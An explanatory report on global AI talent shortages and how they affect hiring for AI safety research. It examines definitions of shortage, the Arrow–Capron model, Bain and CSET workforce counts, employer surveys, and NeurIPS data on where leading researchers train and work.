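# Global AI talent shortages and their effects on the AI safety research workforce

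## What a labour shortage is, and who counts as an AI safety worker

AI safety is the effort to reduce serious risks from artificial intelligence (AI). It includes research on how AI systems behave, tests of finished systems, and work on the laws and company rules that govern them. The AI safety workforce consists of the people paid to do this work and those who run the organisations that do it. It is much smaller than the workforce that builds AI, and employers in both fields report that they cannot hire enough staff. These reported shortages may be connected, because companies that build AI and non-profits that test it often want the same programmers, and the companies can usually pay more.

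Judging these complaints takes a little economics, because "shortage" has several meanings and employers seldom specify which one they have in mind.

### Shortages, vacancies and high pay

*How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) defines a shortage as a lasting imbalance in which employers want to hire more people of a given kind than will take the jobs at the going wage and conditions. If employers would hire 1,200 engineers at $100,000 a year, but only 1,000 engineers would work for that salary, the shortage is 200 engineers. A higher wage would attract more engineers and lead some employers to hire fewer, so at some wage the shortage would disappear.

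High pay on its own is therefore weak evidence of a shortage. The economists Köllő, Nagy and Tóth remark in *How to Define Labour Shortage* that, in a market without friction, one might as well speak of a shortage of Ferraris, because anyone who pays enough can have one. Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher $250 million over four years (Schneier on Security, *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, 2026). If Meta and its rivals can fill every post they want at that level of pay, such researchers are rare and expensive, but there is no shortage of them.

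Vacancies alone are also weak evidence of a shortage. Hiring takes time, so even a balanced market has some, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *It takes more information to understand labor shortages*, warns against reading a shortage into them. A rise in both the number of vacancies and how long they stay open is better evidence. Where such figures are missing, Barnow and colleagues look at what employers do. An employer who cannot find staff will recruit further afield, lower the minimum qualifications, train people, raise pay or turn work away. Barnow and colleagues applied this test to four American occupations with a history of reported shortages, including pharmacists and home care workers, and found no shortage in any at the time, though the study took place during a severe recession.

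Employers' complaints of a shortage need the same scrutiny. Köllő and colleagues note that more than 80 per cent of companies in Hungarian industry complained of a shortage, while their reported vacancies came to barely two per cent. They also cite a study of Russian firms in which those that complained paid below-average wages and did not raise them when they were short of workers. But vacancy figures can understate a shortage, because some firms do not advertise jobs they expect to be unable to fill.

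When applicants' skills don't match the jobs on offer, employers see a shortage of workers while applicants struggle to find work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Zurek's review of the evidence on safety hiring, cites anecdotal reports that many openings for generalists (people who run operations, programmes or organisations and do no research) attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. If these reports are accurate, there is no shortage of people who want to run a safety organisation's operations, but there may well be a shortage of people who have run operations before and also know the field. Whether there is a shortage therefore depends on how narrowly one defines the kind of worker.

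"Shortage" also has a looser sense, which economists call a "social demand shortage": the market balances, but with fewer workers than society would like. Köllő and colleagues recount that David Blank and George Stigler rejected this usage in 1957 because it had no clear criteria. Much of the talk about a shortage of safety staff uses the word this way. Someone who thinks the risks from AI are grave may believe that the world needs ten times as many safety researchers, even if no employer has the money to hire them. They may be right, but training more researchers would not help until someone paid for the jobs.

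### Why a shortage can last: the Arrow–Capron model

In the 1950s, American employers complained for years about a lack of engineers and scientists. Textbook theory could not easily explain this, because wages should have risen until the gap closed. Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958) asked in what sense a shortage could exist in *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*. In *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, Arrow and Capron (1959) gave the answer that economists still cite. Demand keeps growing, and employers raise pay in response to unfilled jobs, but with a delay. By the time pay reaches the level that would have balanced last year's market, demand has grown again.

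In an invented example of the mechanism, 1,000 engineers initially work for $100,000 a year, and employers want exactly 1,000. Each year, the industry grows and employers want 200 more engineers at any given wage. Each extra $1,000 of pay attracts five more engineers and leads employers to want five fewer, so it removes ten vacancies. Employers raise pay by $1,000 for every 20 jobs that were vacant the year before.

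| Year | Wage | Engineers wanted | Engineers available | Unfilled jobs | Wage that would balance the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 200 | $120,000 |
| 2 | $110,000 | 1,350 | 1,050 | 300 | $140,000 |
| 3 | $125,000 | 1,475 | 1,125 | 350 | $160,000 |

Pay rises by a quarter between the first year and the third, but the shortage still grows. It approaches a limit of *g*/(*km*), or 400 jobs, where *g* is the yearly growth in demand (200), *k* is the reaction rate, meaning the pay rise in thousands of dollars per unfilled job (0.05), and *m* is the number of vacancies that each extra $1,000 removes (10). If employers reacted twice as fast, the shortage would stay at 200. If each extra $1,000 drew in only one new engineer instead of five, it would climb towards 667. If demand stopped growing after the third year, the shortage would fall to 175 in the fourth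 and about 88 in the fifth.

The reaction rate depends on institutions, such as the share of workers on long-term contracts, which Köllő and colleagues mention in their summary of the model. A government pay scale would have a similar effect. Faster reactions shrink the shortage but do not change how fast pay eventually rises, which in the example is *g*/*m*, or $20,000 a year. Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, proved both results for any number of linked markets. Rising pay is therefore not a sign that a shortage is about to end. However, an employer who has complained of a shortage for a decade without raising pay does not have a shortage of this type.

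### How fast supply can grow

Training time matters most for workers who need a degree. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) describes the usual cycle. Demand for engineers jumps, but additional graduates take about four years to arrive, so wages rise sharply and employers complain. The high wages draw more students into engineering, and when they graduate four years later, wages drop and people talk of a glut. Migration shortens the cycle because employers can bring in engineers on temporary visas within a year. Students also look further ahead than this cycle implies, which should soften the swings. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that enrolment responds strongly to career prospects and that a model with partly forward-looking students fits the American data.

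Experience is harder to speed up than schooling. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees described "research taste", the ability to pick promising problems and scope them without constant guidance, as perhaps the most essential skill and the most elusive. For policy work, they wanted people who know how a legislature or an agency operates in practice, which they said requires working in or near one, not just reading about it. A university can double the size of a lecture course in a year or two, but people acquire this kind of knowledge beside experienced colleagues, so the number of those colleagues limits how quickly new people can be trained.

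Employers could instead hire senior people from other professions, but this is also slow. In the interviews for *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026), 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, technology and consulting described the move into AI safety as the most complicated of their careers. Governments are further limited because some of their posts require citizenship or a security clearance.

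### Three labour markets under one name

Figures for "the AI workforce" often add together people who have little in common. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, by Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes between people who build AI systems, people who use AI tools in other jobs, and people whose tasks AI is changing. Builders are those who design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI systems, including non-technical staff, such as project managers, who contribute directly. People with the same job title may be classified differently. For example, the definition includes a business analyst who helps a data science team develop an AI product, but not one who builds dashboards and understands machine learning in outline. This narrow definition gives about 519,000 workers in the United States, compared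 with nearly 28 million under CSET's earlier one.

Supply responds to demand at a different speed in each group. A bookkeeper can learn an AI tool in weeks. In a comment that CSET republished some years ago, the economist David Autor said that most AI tools do not take years of training, unlike surgery or nuclear engineering, where supply can lag demand by five to ten years. According to the accompanying analysis, any real shortage was probably confined to a few specialised roles such as research scientists. The analysis predates the recent boom, and demand for builders has grown since, but the reasoning about training times still applies.

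### What safety workers do, and for whom

Safety workers do not all belong to one of these groups. Technical safety researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as intended, have much the same skills as the builders. So do evaluators, who test whether the systems behave that way, often by red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke failures). The OpenAI Foundation treats both as one field in the job notice *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* (2026). The people MATS Research interviewed divided safety work differently within the frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general models. Researchers there try out new safety methods, while other engineers build those methods into products without making the products perform worse. The companies fill these engineering posts mostly from their existing staff.

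Security specialists protect AI companies against theft and attack, and come from the broader computer security industry. Policy staff analyse or draft rules, lobby, or make sure a company complies. Operations staff handle contracts, payroll and recruitment. Zurek says organisations can hire an accountant from any sector but usually want a programme manager who already knows the field.

Grantmakers decide which projects receive philanthropic money, and Zurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 of them work in AI safety worldwide. In the 80,000 Hours career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, the director says, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving was recruiting and is the main funder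 of 80,000 Hours, so it has an interest in making this claim. The claim is still specific, and it describes how a shortage of grantmakers can hold up the hiring of all other workers in the field.

The mix of skills differs by employer. Zurek counted the skill labels on safety and security jobs that 80,000 Hours advertised between March 2023 and March 2026, in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026):

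| Employer | Postings | Most frequent skills (share of postings) |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | Information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% |
| Governments and public bodies | 386 | Policy 55%, research 48%, software engineering 24% |
| Non-profits | 440 | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 86%, policy 22%, information security 20% |

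One posting can carry several labels. More than half of the postings fall outside the four categories, and many of these come from small companies. One British institute placed 215 of the 386 public-sector postings. The table covers the jobs employers advertised but doesn't identify which ones they failed to fill.

### How a general shortage could reach safety work

AI talent shortages affect the safety workforce most directly through competition for the same people. In Arrow's model of linked markets, a pay rise in one occupation draws workers out of related ones, where pay usually ends up rising too, even if demand there has not grown. A safety organisation with no plans to expand could thus lose applicants because AI companies are expanding. There is little direct evidence of this. 80,000 Hours reports that governments setting up AI safety institutes had to find hundreds of people willing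 to turn down lucrative corporate jobs, and that many came from non-profits, so safety employers also recruit from one another. It also describes a grantmaker who flew abroad and persuaded a researcher to leave a company for a safety organisation. These accounts don't include counts of how many people moved in each direction. A researcher who leaves a non-profit for a company also remains in safety work if they join its safety team rather than a product team.

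Competition also raises the pay that people ask for, including those who stay. A non-profit with $3 million a year for salaries can employ 20 people at $150,000 or 15 at $200,000. By mid-2025, companies were offering new AI PhDs high six-figure and even seven-figure pay, according to *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025). *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of $1.5 million a year between the top one per cent of publishing scientists in industry and comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. The average researcher who leaves a university for industry sees earnings rise by 63 per cent relative to similar people who change jobs within academia, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study. Some safety staff accept less because they care about the work, and donors can make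 up part of the difference. Coefficient Giving (2025) expected its technical safety grants to grow from $40 million to more than $130 million in a single year. A government department on a fixed pay scale is less able to raise salaries.

The loss of teachers and mentors takes longer to have an effect. Simon Business School's *AI Brain Drain* identifies 211 AI professors who took full-time or part-time industry posts between 2004 and 2018. Departing professors' papers accounted for 4 per cent of citations to their universities' AI research in 2010 and 20 per cent in 2018, so the later leavers were among the most influential. It is disputed whether these departures explain the shortage of teachers. CSET found the evidence of a teaching gap strong enough to warrant attention but doubted that company poaching was the main cause. According to Inside Higher Ed's account of CSET's work, AI experts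 still wanted academic careers, but universities had not created posts as fast as student numbers grew. If so, creating more professorships would help more than matching company salaries.

In safety research, senior researchers who guide newcomers play the professor's role. MATS Research's interviewees said that each can supervise only a few juniors before the work suffers, so they hire people who need little supervision. The 10 or more employers consulted for BlueDot Impact's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* likewise most wanted people who can lead work independently. One departure can therefore reduce the number of juniors an organisation can take on. If a senior researcher who could guide four juniors leaves for a product team, the organisation loses that researcher and, until it finds a replacement, the capacity to take on those four.

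## Bain's forecast of unfilled AI jobs, and a count that tests it

How hard companies compete with safety organisations for staff depends partly on how short of people the companies are. Bain & Company, a management consultancy, estimates in *Widening talent gap threatens executives' AI ambitions* (2025) that by 2027, employers could fail to fill one in two AI jobs in the United States. It made similar forecasts for four other countries. The numbers of jobs and workers in the table are Bain's, and the last two columns are calculated from them by subtraction and division.

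| Country | AI jobs in 2027 | AI workers in 2027 | Unfilled jobs | Share unfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | over 1.3 million | under 645,000 | over 655,000 | about 50% |
| Germany | 190,000–219,000 | 62,000 | 128,000–157,000 | 67–72% |
| United Kingdom | up to 255,000 | 105,000 | up to 150,000 | up to 59% |
| India | over 2.3 million | about 1.2 million | about 1.1 million | about 48% |
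| Australia | up to 146,000 | 84,000 | up to 62,000 | up to 42% |

The British and Australian shares are upper limits, because Bain gives only the highest number of jobs it expects there. Its wording for the United States, "up to more than 1.3 million", could mean either a maximum or a minimum. The Indian figure is also less precise than it looks. ThePrint quoted Saikat Banerjee, a Bain partner in India, as expecting 1.5 to 2 times as many openings as available workers, which would leave a third to a half of the jobs empty.

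Bain's announcement doesn't define an AI job or explain how Bain arrived at these totals. It does say that since 2019, AI-related job postings have increased by 21 per cent a year and pay for AI skills by 11 per cent. Over five years, those rates would multiply postings by 2.6 and pay by 1.7. Bain may have projected trends like these to 2027, but it doesn't say so.

Bain also switches between "jobs" in the United States and Britain and "job openings" in Germany and India. Subtracting the number of workers only makes sense for jobs, meaning all the posts employers want, filled or not. If India had 2.3 million openings, most of its 1.2 million AI workers could not fill them, because they would already be working elsewhere.

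The forecast also leaves out pay. A shortage exists at a particular wage, and Bain doesn't specify one for 2027. If pay keeps rising by 11 per cent a year, some employers will decide they can do without another engineer, and they will want to fill fewer jobs than a projection from past postings suggests.

### CSET's count of people who build AI

In June 2026, Rathinam and Kinoshita of CSET published a count of American AI development workers, the people who build AI systems, with a detailed explanation of their method. They started with 484.6 million US job postings from January 2010 to February 2026, collected by the data company Lightcast, and trained a classifier to separate AI development jobs from all others.

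Experts first labelled 1,023 postings by hand and judged 230 of them to be AI development jobs. They included a posting if the person hired would clearly contribute directly to building an AI system. If that was doubtful, they included it only when the job clearly required technical knowledge of AI.

The researchers then wrote more than 60 rough rules for labelling postings automatically. Some rules look for keywords: the phrase "build machine learning pipelines" counts in favour, and the job title "attorney" counts against. Others have a language model judge the duties. The rules often disagree, so a statistical program learned how to combine them from their pattern of agreement and gave each of 50,000 postings a provisional label. Rathinam and Kinoshita trained the classifier on those labels and ran it on the whole collection.

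They tested the classifier on 108 further postings that they had labelled by hand. It got 99 right, or 92 per cent. It found 43 of the 45 AI development jobs and wrongly accepted 7 of the other 63 postings. This accuracy may not carry over to the full collection, because AI development jobs made up 42 per cent of the test postings but less than 1 per cent of all postings in 2025. When these jobs are so rare, even a small error rate among the other postings can distort the count. If the classifier wrongly accepted one in a thousand of the roughly 41 million postings in 2025, it would add about 41,000 false cases, an eighth of the total reported for that year.

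That total was 331,445 postings, or about 0.8 per cent of all US job postings in 2025. It makes up about a fifth of the 1.6 million AI development postings that the classifier found for the whole period since 2010. The number fell in 2023, perhaps as part of a wider drop in demand for technical staff, but the share of all postings has risen again since 2024. A forecast that extended the trend from either 2022 or 2023 would therefore have missed the change that followed.

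Rathinam and Kinoshita estimated the number of AI development workers by assuming that the share of AI development jobs in each occupation was the same as the share of AI development postings. For example, 52 per cent of data scientist postings were for AI development, so they counted 52 per cent of employed data scientists as AI development workers. Adding up all occupations gave about 519,000 workers in the United States in March 2026, or 0.3 per cent of everyone employed.

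The assumption is plausible, and other studies of skills have used it, but nobody has tested it directly for AI jobs. In a fast-growing speciality, recent postings contain more of the new work than existing jobs do, which would make the count too high, while postings from ten years ago would make it too low. The count also leaves out people with no online profile, though probably few AI workers lack one.

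### Why postings are not unfilled jobs

Job postings are an imperfect measure of vacancies, the jobs that employers are trying to fill now, so comparing 331,445 postings with 519,000 workers does not show that American employers are short of 331,445 people. In an April 2026 explanation of its approach, CSET noted that employers fill some jobs without advertising them and advertise "ghost jobs" that they don't intend to fill. Some postings also list duties and skills copied from a human resources template, or qualifications that the employer hopes for but does not need. In the notes to a 2026 chart, Bain & Company itself cautions that job postings are a leading indicator of demand but "do not measure employment levels".

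The postings are also a flow, counted over twelve months, while the workers are a stock, counted at one moment. Employers may have filled most of the advertised jobs within weeks. To estimate how many jobs were open at one moment, one can multiply the postings per year by the average time a job stays open, in years. The next table does this with CSET's figures for a range of assumed times, with the simplifying assumption that each posting stands for one real job.

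| Average time a job stays open | Jobs open at any moment | Share of all AI development jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 28,000 | 5% |
| 3 months | 83,000 | 14% |
| 6 months | 166,000 | 24% |
| 12 months | 331,000 | 39% |
| 19 months | 525,000 | 50% |

The average AI development job would have had to stay open for about 19 months for half of all such jobs to have been unfilled. For Bain's forecast gap of 655,000 jobs in America, the average job would have to stay open for almost two years at the 2025 rate of posting, or 16 months if postings grew by 21 per cent a year until 2027. Some jobs do take that long to fill, but it is hard to believe that the average AI job does.

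Some firms don't advertise posts they expect they can't fill, so the forecast could in principle still be right. But if jobs stayed open for three months on average, employers would need more than five unadvertised vacancies for every advertised one for half of all jobs to be empty.

### How the definition changes the total

This arithmetic applies to people who build AI, but Bain may have counted a different group. CSET's earlier, broader method, the source of the figure of nearly 28 million American AI workers, counted everyone in a list of relevant occupations. Under that method, the same collection contains 80 million AI postings instead of 1.6 million. Both older totals are at least 50 times as large as the new ones. CSET has since moved its public map of AI employment to the narrow definition, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updates to PATHWISE, our emerging technology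 talent tracking tool*.

Counting whole occupations inflates the total because many people in them do other work. Some machine learning engineers, for example, build ordinary software. Nearly half of data scientist postings and 6 per cent of machine learning engineer postings are not for AI development. Stanford, Brookings, the OECD and others instead count a posting as an AI job if it lists at least one AI skill. That method picks up new kinds of work quickly, but it also includes jobs in which AI plays a marginal part. The count therefore rises when employers start mentioning AI in their advertisements, even if the jobs haven't changed. Some of the 21 per cent annual growth that Bain reports in "AI-related" postings could come from this change in wording.

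A forecast can show a shortage that does not exist if demand is defined more broadly than supply. Suppose a forecaster counts every job advertisement that mentions AI as demand, including one for a marketing manager who can use a chatbot, but counts only people with job titles such as "machine learning engineer" as supply. The forecast will show a large gap, even though thousands of marketing managers could do the advertised job.

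Bain expected fewer than 645,000 American AI workers in 2027, which is at most 24 per cent above CSET's count for March 2026. This suggests that it defined AI workers fairly narrowly, since a broad definition would have put the supply in the millions. If it defined AI jobs just as narrowly, the calculation about open jobs applies to its forecast. If it defined them more broadly, part of the gap comes from the mismatch between the two definitions.

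This problem dates back to at least 2017, when researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent, with the recruitment portal zhipin.com, estimated that the world had about 300,000 people in AI, a third of them still students, while industry needed millions, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s AI dreams stymied by shortage of talent*. A report from The Verge, reproduced in Slashdot's *Tencent Says There Are Only 300,000 AI Engineers Worldwide*, called the numbers "unavoidably speculative" and noted that Tencent gave little detail about its method. By CSET's broad definition, 9 per cent of all employed Americans belonged to the AI workforce in 2019. That is many millions of people in one country, far more than two years of growth could explain.

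Estimates of the number of top AI experts also varied. Tencent thought that fewer than 1,000 people could steer AI research. At about the same time, an independent laboratory told The New York Times that 10,000 people had the skills to lead serious new AI projects.

### What employers say in surveys

Surveys avoid some of these problems, since employers presumably know whether they are struggling to hire. But the largest survey, ManpowerGroup's *Global Talent Shortage Reaches Turning Point as AI Skills Claim Top Spot* (2026), is not mainly about AI. The staffing company interviewed 39,063 employers in 41 countries in October 2025, and 72 per cent reported difficulty filling jobs. That figure is a share of employers, not of jobs, so a company with one hard-to-fill vacancy and a thousand filled posts counts the same as a company that can't hire anyone.

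The answers also barely differ between industries. In the information industry, 75 per cent of employers reported difficulty, against 74 per cent in hospitality. According to ManpowerGroup's *Global Talent Shortage* (2026), the worldwide figure was 40 per cent in 2016, peaked at 77 per cent in 2023 and has fallen every year since, even as demand for AI skills grew. China, which has one of the world's largest AI industries, had the lowest figure of any country, at 48 per cent. A lack of AI engineers is therefore not the main cause of these complaints.

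AI skills narrowly topped the list of skills that employers find hard to obtain. Twenty per cent named the development of AI models and applications, compared with 19 per cent for engineering and 18 per cent for sales and marketing. Another 19 per cent named AI literacy, the ability to use AI tools, which takes far less training. When ManpowerGroup asked how employers were responding to these difficulties, 27 per cent mentioned training their staff and only 19 per cent mentioned raising wages. Barnow and colleagues would expect both responses in a real shortage, but the low figure for wages suggests that many employers want more staff without paying more for them.

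A smaller survey for the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, covered AI engineers specifically. *2026 State of Tech Talent Report* (Gerosa, Lawson and Hermansen, 2026) draws on answers from 400 people who hire, train or manage technical staff. In February 2026, 47 per cent described their organisation as understaffed in AI and machine learning engineering, down from 59 per cent a year earlier. Over the same period, far more organisations reported that AI had led them to add AI specialists than to cut them. Demand was therefore growing while understaffing declined, which is consistent with supply catching up. The evidence is not strong, because the respondents were not the same people in both years.

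An organisation can also be understaffed without facing a shortage in the economist's sense. In the same survey, 47 per cent named a tight budget as an obstacle to adopting new technology, and 41 per cent named a lack of skilled staff. An organisation that wants three more engineers but can't afford any would remain understaffed even if many engineers were looking for work.

Like Bain and ManpowerGroup, the Linux Foundation has something to sell. Its education arm offers courses and certificates, and the head of that arm wrote the foreword to the report, whose subtitle refers to "a skills crisis with an upskilling answer". Such commercial interests make the recommendations less informative, because consultants tend to recommend reorganisation, staffing firms recruitment, and training providers courses. They don't make the figures false, and the fall from 59 to 47 per cent runs against the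 foundation's interest.

### Is there a general shortage?

CSET's earlier research suggests that there was no general shortage of AI workers before the recent boom. In 2021, CSET used employment and wages from 2015 to 2019 to assess several occupations that contribute to AI. Both measures rose extremely fast for computer research scientists, so demand for them probably exceeded supply. Software developers and data scientists were also in high demand, but the education system seemed to be meeting it. CSET found no notable gap between supply and demand for project managers or user interface designers. Demand for AI workers as a whole had grown no faster than demand for American workers in general.

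Diana Gehlhaus, who worked on the study, explained some of the reasons in The Hill's *The reality of America’s AI talent shortages*. Research scientists need years of advanced education, so their number can't rise quickly. The supply of developers had grown as students responded to the market. Computer science and engineering were the fastest-growing undergraduate subjects between 2015 and 2018 and added more than 200,000 graduates. She also distinguished a real scarcity of skills from a local shortage, in which one employer or region can't find staff. Local shortages can result from low pay, poor hiring practices, few chances of promotion or needlessly specific requirements. An employer with any of these problems will report a shortage in good faith, but training more engineers nationally may do little to help.

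David Autor's remark about training times supports the same conclusion. He told Tech Brew, in *AI Hiring Is Hard, but That Doesn’t Mean There’s a Skills Gap* (2021), that employers scramble for staff whenever a field becomes fashionable. If most AI tools don't take years to learn, the scramble should end once enough people have learned them.

Employers can reply that these arguments rest on data that end in 2019, before generative AI, and that they have had trouble hiring since. If Bain is right that pay for AI skills has risen by 11 per cent a year since 2019, that supports their case, because firms seldom bid up wages for people who are easy to find. They can also point out that a graduate is not yet an experienced engineer. In Gardiner & Theobald's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025* (2025), which the consultancy carried out for the British government, 35 per cent of organisations were struggling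 to fill AI jobs. They most often blamed candidates' lack of work experience (31 per cent) or technical skills (30 per cent), and senior posts were especially hard to fill.

Only 119 of the 3,940 organisations Gardiner & Theobald wrote to answered the survey, and those with hiring problems may have been the keenest to do so. The results also depend heavily on the question. Of the respondents, 97 per cent saw at least one skills gap in the market, but only 28 per cent said that a lack of technical skills had kept them from meeting their business goals. Still, the complaint about experience is specific, and it doesn't conflict with CSET's finding, because a country can have plenty of new graduates and too few people who have built and run an AI system.

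On balance, the evidence points to a shortage of research scientists and experienced engineers, but gives little support to the idea that half of all AI jobs will go unfilled. Safety organisations may still struggle to hire, because they mostly want people who can lead technical work independently, and those people come from the part of the market where a shortage is most likely.

### A test for any forecast

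In *More Than 1 in 2 AI Roles in the UK Could Go* (June 2026), the payroll company Native Teams and the recruitment firm Robert Walters predict that British employers will want almost 300,000 AI professionals by 2028, while the domestic supply will be 137,000, a gap of more than 160,000, or about 54 per cent of the jobs. They extended current estimates of demand and supply using past growth, a method they call "directional scenario-modelling". Bain's British figures for 2027 are similar, but this is weak confirmation, since Bain may have extended the same trends.

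Five questions help to judge such a forecast:

1. Does the same definition apply to the jobs and to the workers? Native Teams and Robert Walters write of "AI professionals" and don't define them in their announcement, so a reader can't tell.
2. How long would the jobs have to stay open? Divide the gap by the number of jobs that employers advertise in a year. If British employers advertised 100,000 AI jobs a year (an invented figure), a gap of 163,000 would mean that the average job stayed open for more than 19 months.
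3. What could close the gap in the meantime? The forecast covers only domestic supply, so every engineer whom a British company hires from abroad reduces the gap. Higher pay would reduce it too, but the announcement contains no figures for pay.
4. Does the author sell the remedy? Robert Walters recruits staff, Native Teams runs payrolls in more than 95 countries, and the two recommend hiring abroad. ITPro's *UK faces huge AI talent shortage* adds that, by their own figures, companies save between 40 and 68 per cent by hiring in the ten main countries of origin. Some of this hiring may therefore be a way to cut costs, and would happen without any shortage at home.
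5. Does the forecast fit what employers report now? In early 2025, about a third of the organisations that answered Gardiner & Theobald were struggling to fill AI jobs, and an organisation can struggle with one post while filling all its others. The share of AI jobs standing empty was therefore probably well below a third, and it would have to rise steeply to pass one half by 2028.

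## Where leading AI researchers train and work: the NeurIPS author studies

Research scientists are the AI workers most likely to be in short supply, and safety organisations need many of the same people. An employer in London or San Francisco can hire them only if they already live nearby or are willing and able to move. The best long-running evidence on where they live comes from the Global AI Talent Tracker, which the American think tank MacroPolo started in 2020. MacroPolo closed in 2025. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published a third edition in September 2026, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*

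### How the tracker works

Each edition treats researchers with papers at the NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) conference as the world's elite AI researchers. The conference accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. Each edition uses the country of a researcher's first degree as their origin and the country of their current institution as their place of work. Someone with a bachelor's degree from Tsinghua University in Beijing, a doctorate from Stanford and a job at Google in California therefore counts as a researcher of Chinese origin working in the United States. Doctoral students count as working at their universities, so some of the researchers counted as working in a country are still in training.

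MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes a random sample of 186 papers from NeurIPS 2022, with 867 authors whose careers the staff looked up on LinkedIn and personal websites. MacroPolo put the margin of error at 7 percentage points, which is about right for 186 independent observations, while 867 independent observations would give about 3 points. Co-authors often work in the same place, so the true margin probably lies between the two.

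NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers with 25,677 authors in 2025, and the Carnegie study covers 10,280 of those authors, or 40 per cent. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, says the data come from OpenReview, the website where researchers submit papers and enter their own career histories. AI tools processed the histories and people checked the results. The sample is much larger than MacroPolo's, but it isn't random because it includes only authors with a complete history.

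### What changed between 2022 and 2025

*최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper 헤럴드경제 (Herald Economy), gives many of the study's detailed figures. The table uses these alongside the published summary.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work in China | 27% | 41% |
| Work in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| First degree from China | 46% | 57% |
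| First degree from the United States | 20% | 13% |
| First degree from Europe (without Britain) | 7.2% | 6.4% |
| First degree from India | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| First degree from South Korea | 4.8% | 5.7% |

China is also keeping a larger share of the people it trains. Among authors with a Chinese first degree, 69 per cent worked in China in 2025, up from 57 per cent in 2022, while the share working in the United States fell from 32 to 21 per cent. The United States still had the highest retention rate, at 89 per cent, followed by South Korea at 77 per cent. Europe's rate was 60 per cent.

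Asian institutions also rose in the ranking. Google came first in 2022, but Peking University and Tsinghua took the top two places in 2025, and South Korea's KAIST rose from 15th to third. Singapore's two main universities climbed from 25th and 29th to 13th and 16th. ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of the ranking, although Europe as a whole attracted a slightly larger share of authors than before.

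India trains fewer of these researchers than its size would suggest, and has never had an institution in the ranking. The share of Indian-trained authors who work in the United States has also fallen, continuing an earlier trend. According to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), nearly all Indian-trained authors went abroad in 2019, but a fifth were working in India by 2022.

### How China can lose researchers and still have the most

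China has the largest share of authors but also the largest net loss, and the counts show how both can be true. The American figure in the first row is derived from the other three by subtraction.

| Authors in the 2025 sample | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree there | 5,903 | 1,369 |
| Of these, now work elsewhere | 1,847 | 155 |
| Came from elsewhere | 118 | 2,300 |
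| Work there now | 4,174 | 3,514 |
| Net flow | −1,729 | +2,145 |

China trained more than four times as many of these authors as the United States did. Even after losing almost a third of them and attracting very few from abroad, China still has more than the United States, including the 2,300 the United States recruited from other countries.

These flows are totals over whole careers. An author who left Beijing in 2005 and one who left in 2024 both count towards the 1,847, so the figures do not mean that China lost 1,729 researchers in 2025.

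China needed two changes to overtake the United States: a larger share of the world's graduates, and a higher retention rate. If Chinese graduates had chosen China and America in the same proportions as in 2022, China would have had about 34 per cent of the 2025 sample and the United States 40 per cent. If the retention rate had risen but China's share of first degrees had stayed at 46 per cent, the result would have been roughly 33 to 38 in America's favour. (The second calculation assumes that authors from other countries would have chosen their workplaces as they did in 2025.)

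The American workforce depends heavily on people who took their first degree in China. They account for about 1,250 of the 3,514 authors in the United States, slightly more than the 1,214 who took theirs in America.

### How far to trust the measure

A serious weakness of the study is that it leaves out 60 per cent of the authors, who were not chosen at random. China leads by 660 people in the sample, but the two countries would be level if the American share of the 15,397 missing authors were 4.3 percentage points higher than the Chinese share. That could happen if, for instance, Chinese authors fill in their OpenReview profiles more carefully than American ones.

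An independent count makes this less likely. In March 2026, The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference, with almost 4,000 authors. It found that 37 per cent were in Chinese organisations and 32 per cent in American ones, and that China's retention rate was 68 per cent. China's five-point lead is close to that in the Carnegie study, though the sample is too small to establish it beyond doubt. The Economist put the share who began their careers in China at 51 per cent, six points lower than in the Carnegie study, so Carnegie's larger sample may somewhat over-represent Chinese graduates.

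An analysis of more than 5,000 papers at the International Conference on Learning Representations in April 2026 shows a similar pattern. Mainland China accounted for about 44 per cent of the total from the 50 institutions that contributed most, and Hong Kong for a further 7.7 per cent, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026). These percentages exclude smaller institutions, so they aren't comparable with those for NeurIPS.

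The 2022 baseline is also uncertain. The counts in 헤럴드경제 include 1,460 authors with Chinese degrees in 2022. If they were 46.3 per cent of the total, the base was about 3,150 people, not the 867 MacroPolo described. Published shares for that year also differ. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives 42 per cent for American institutions and 28 per cent for Chinese ones. China's gain is large enough to appear whichever baseline is used, but some smaller changes are not.

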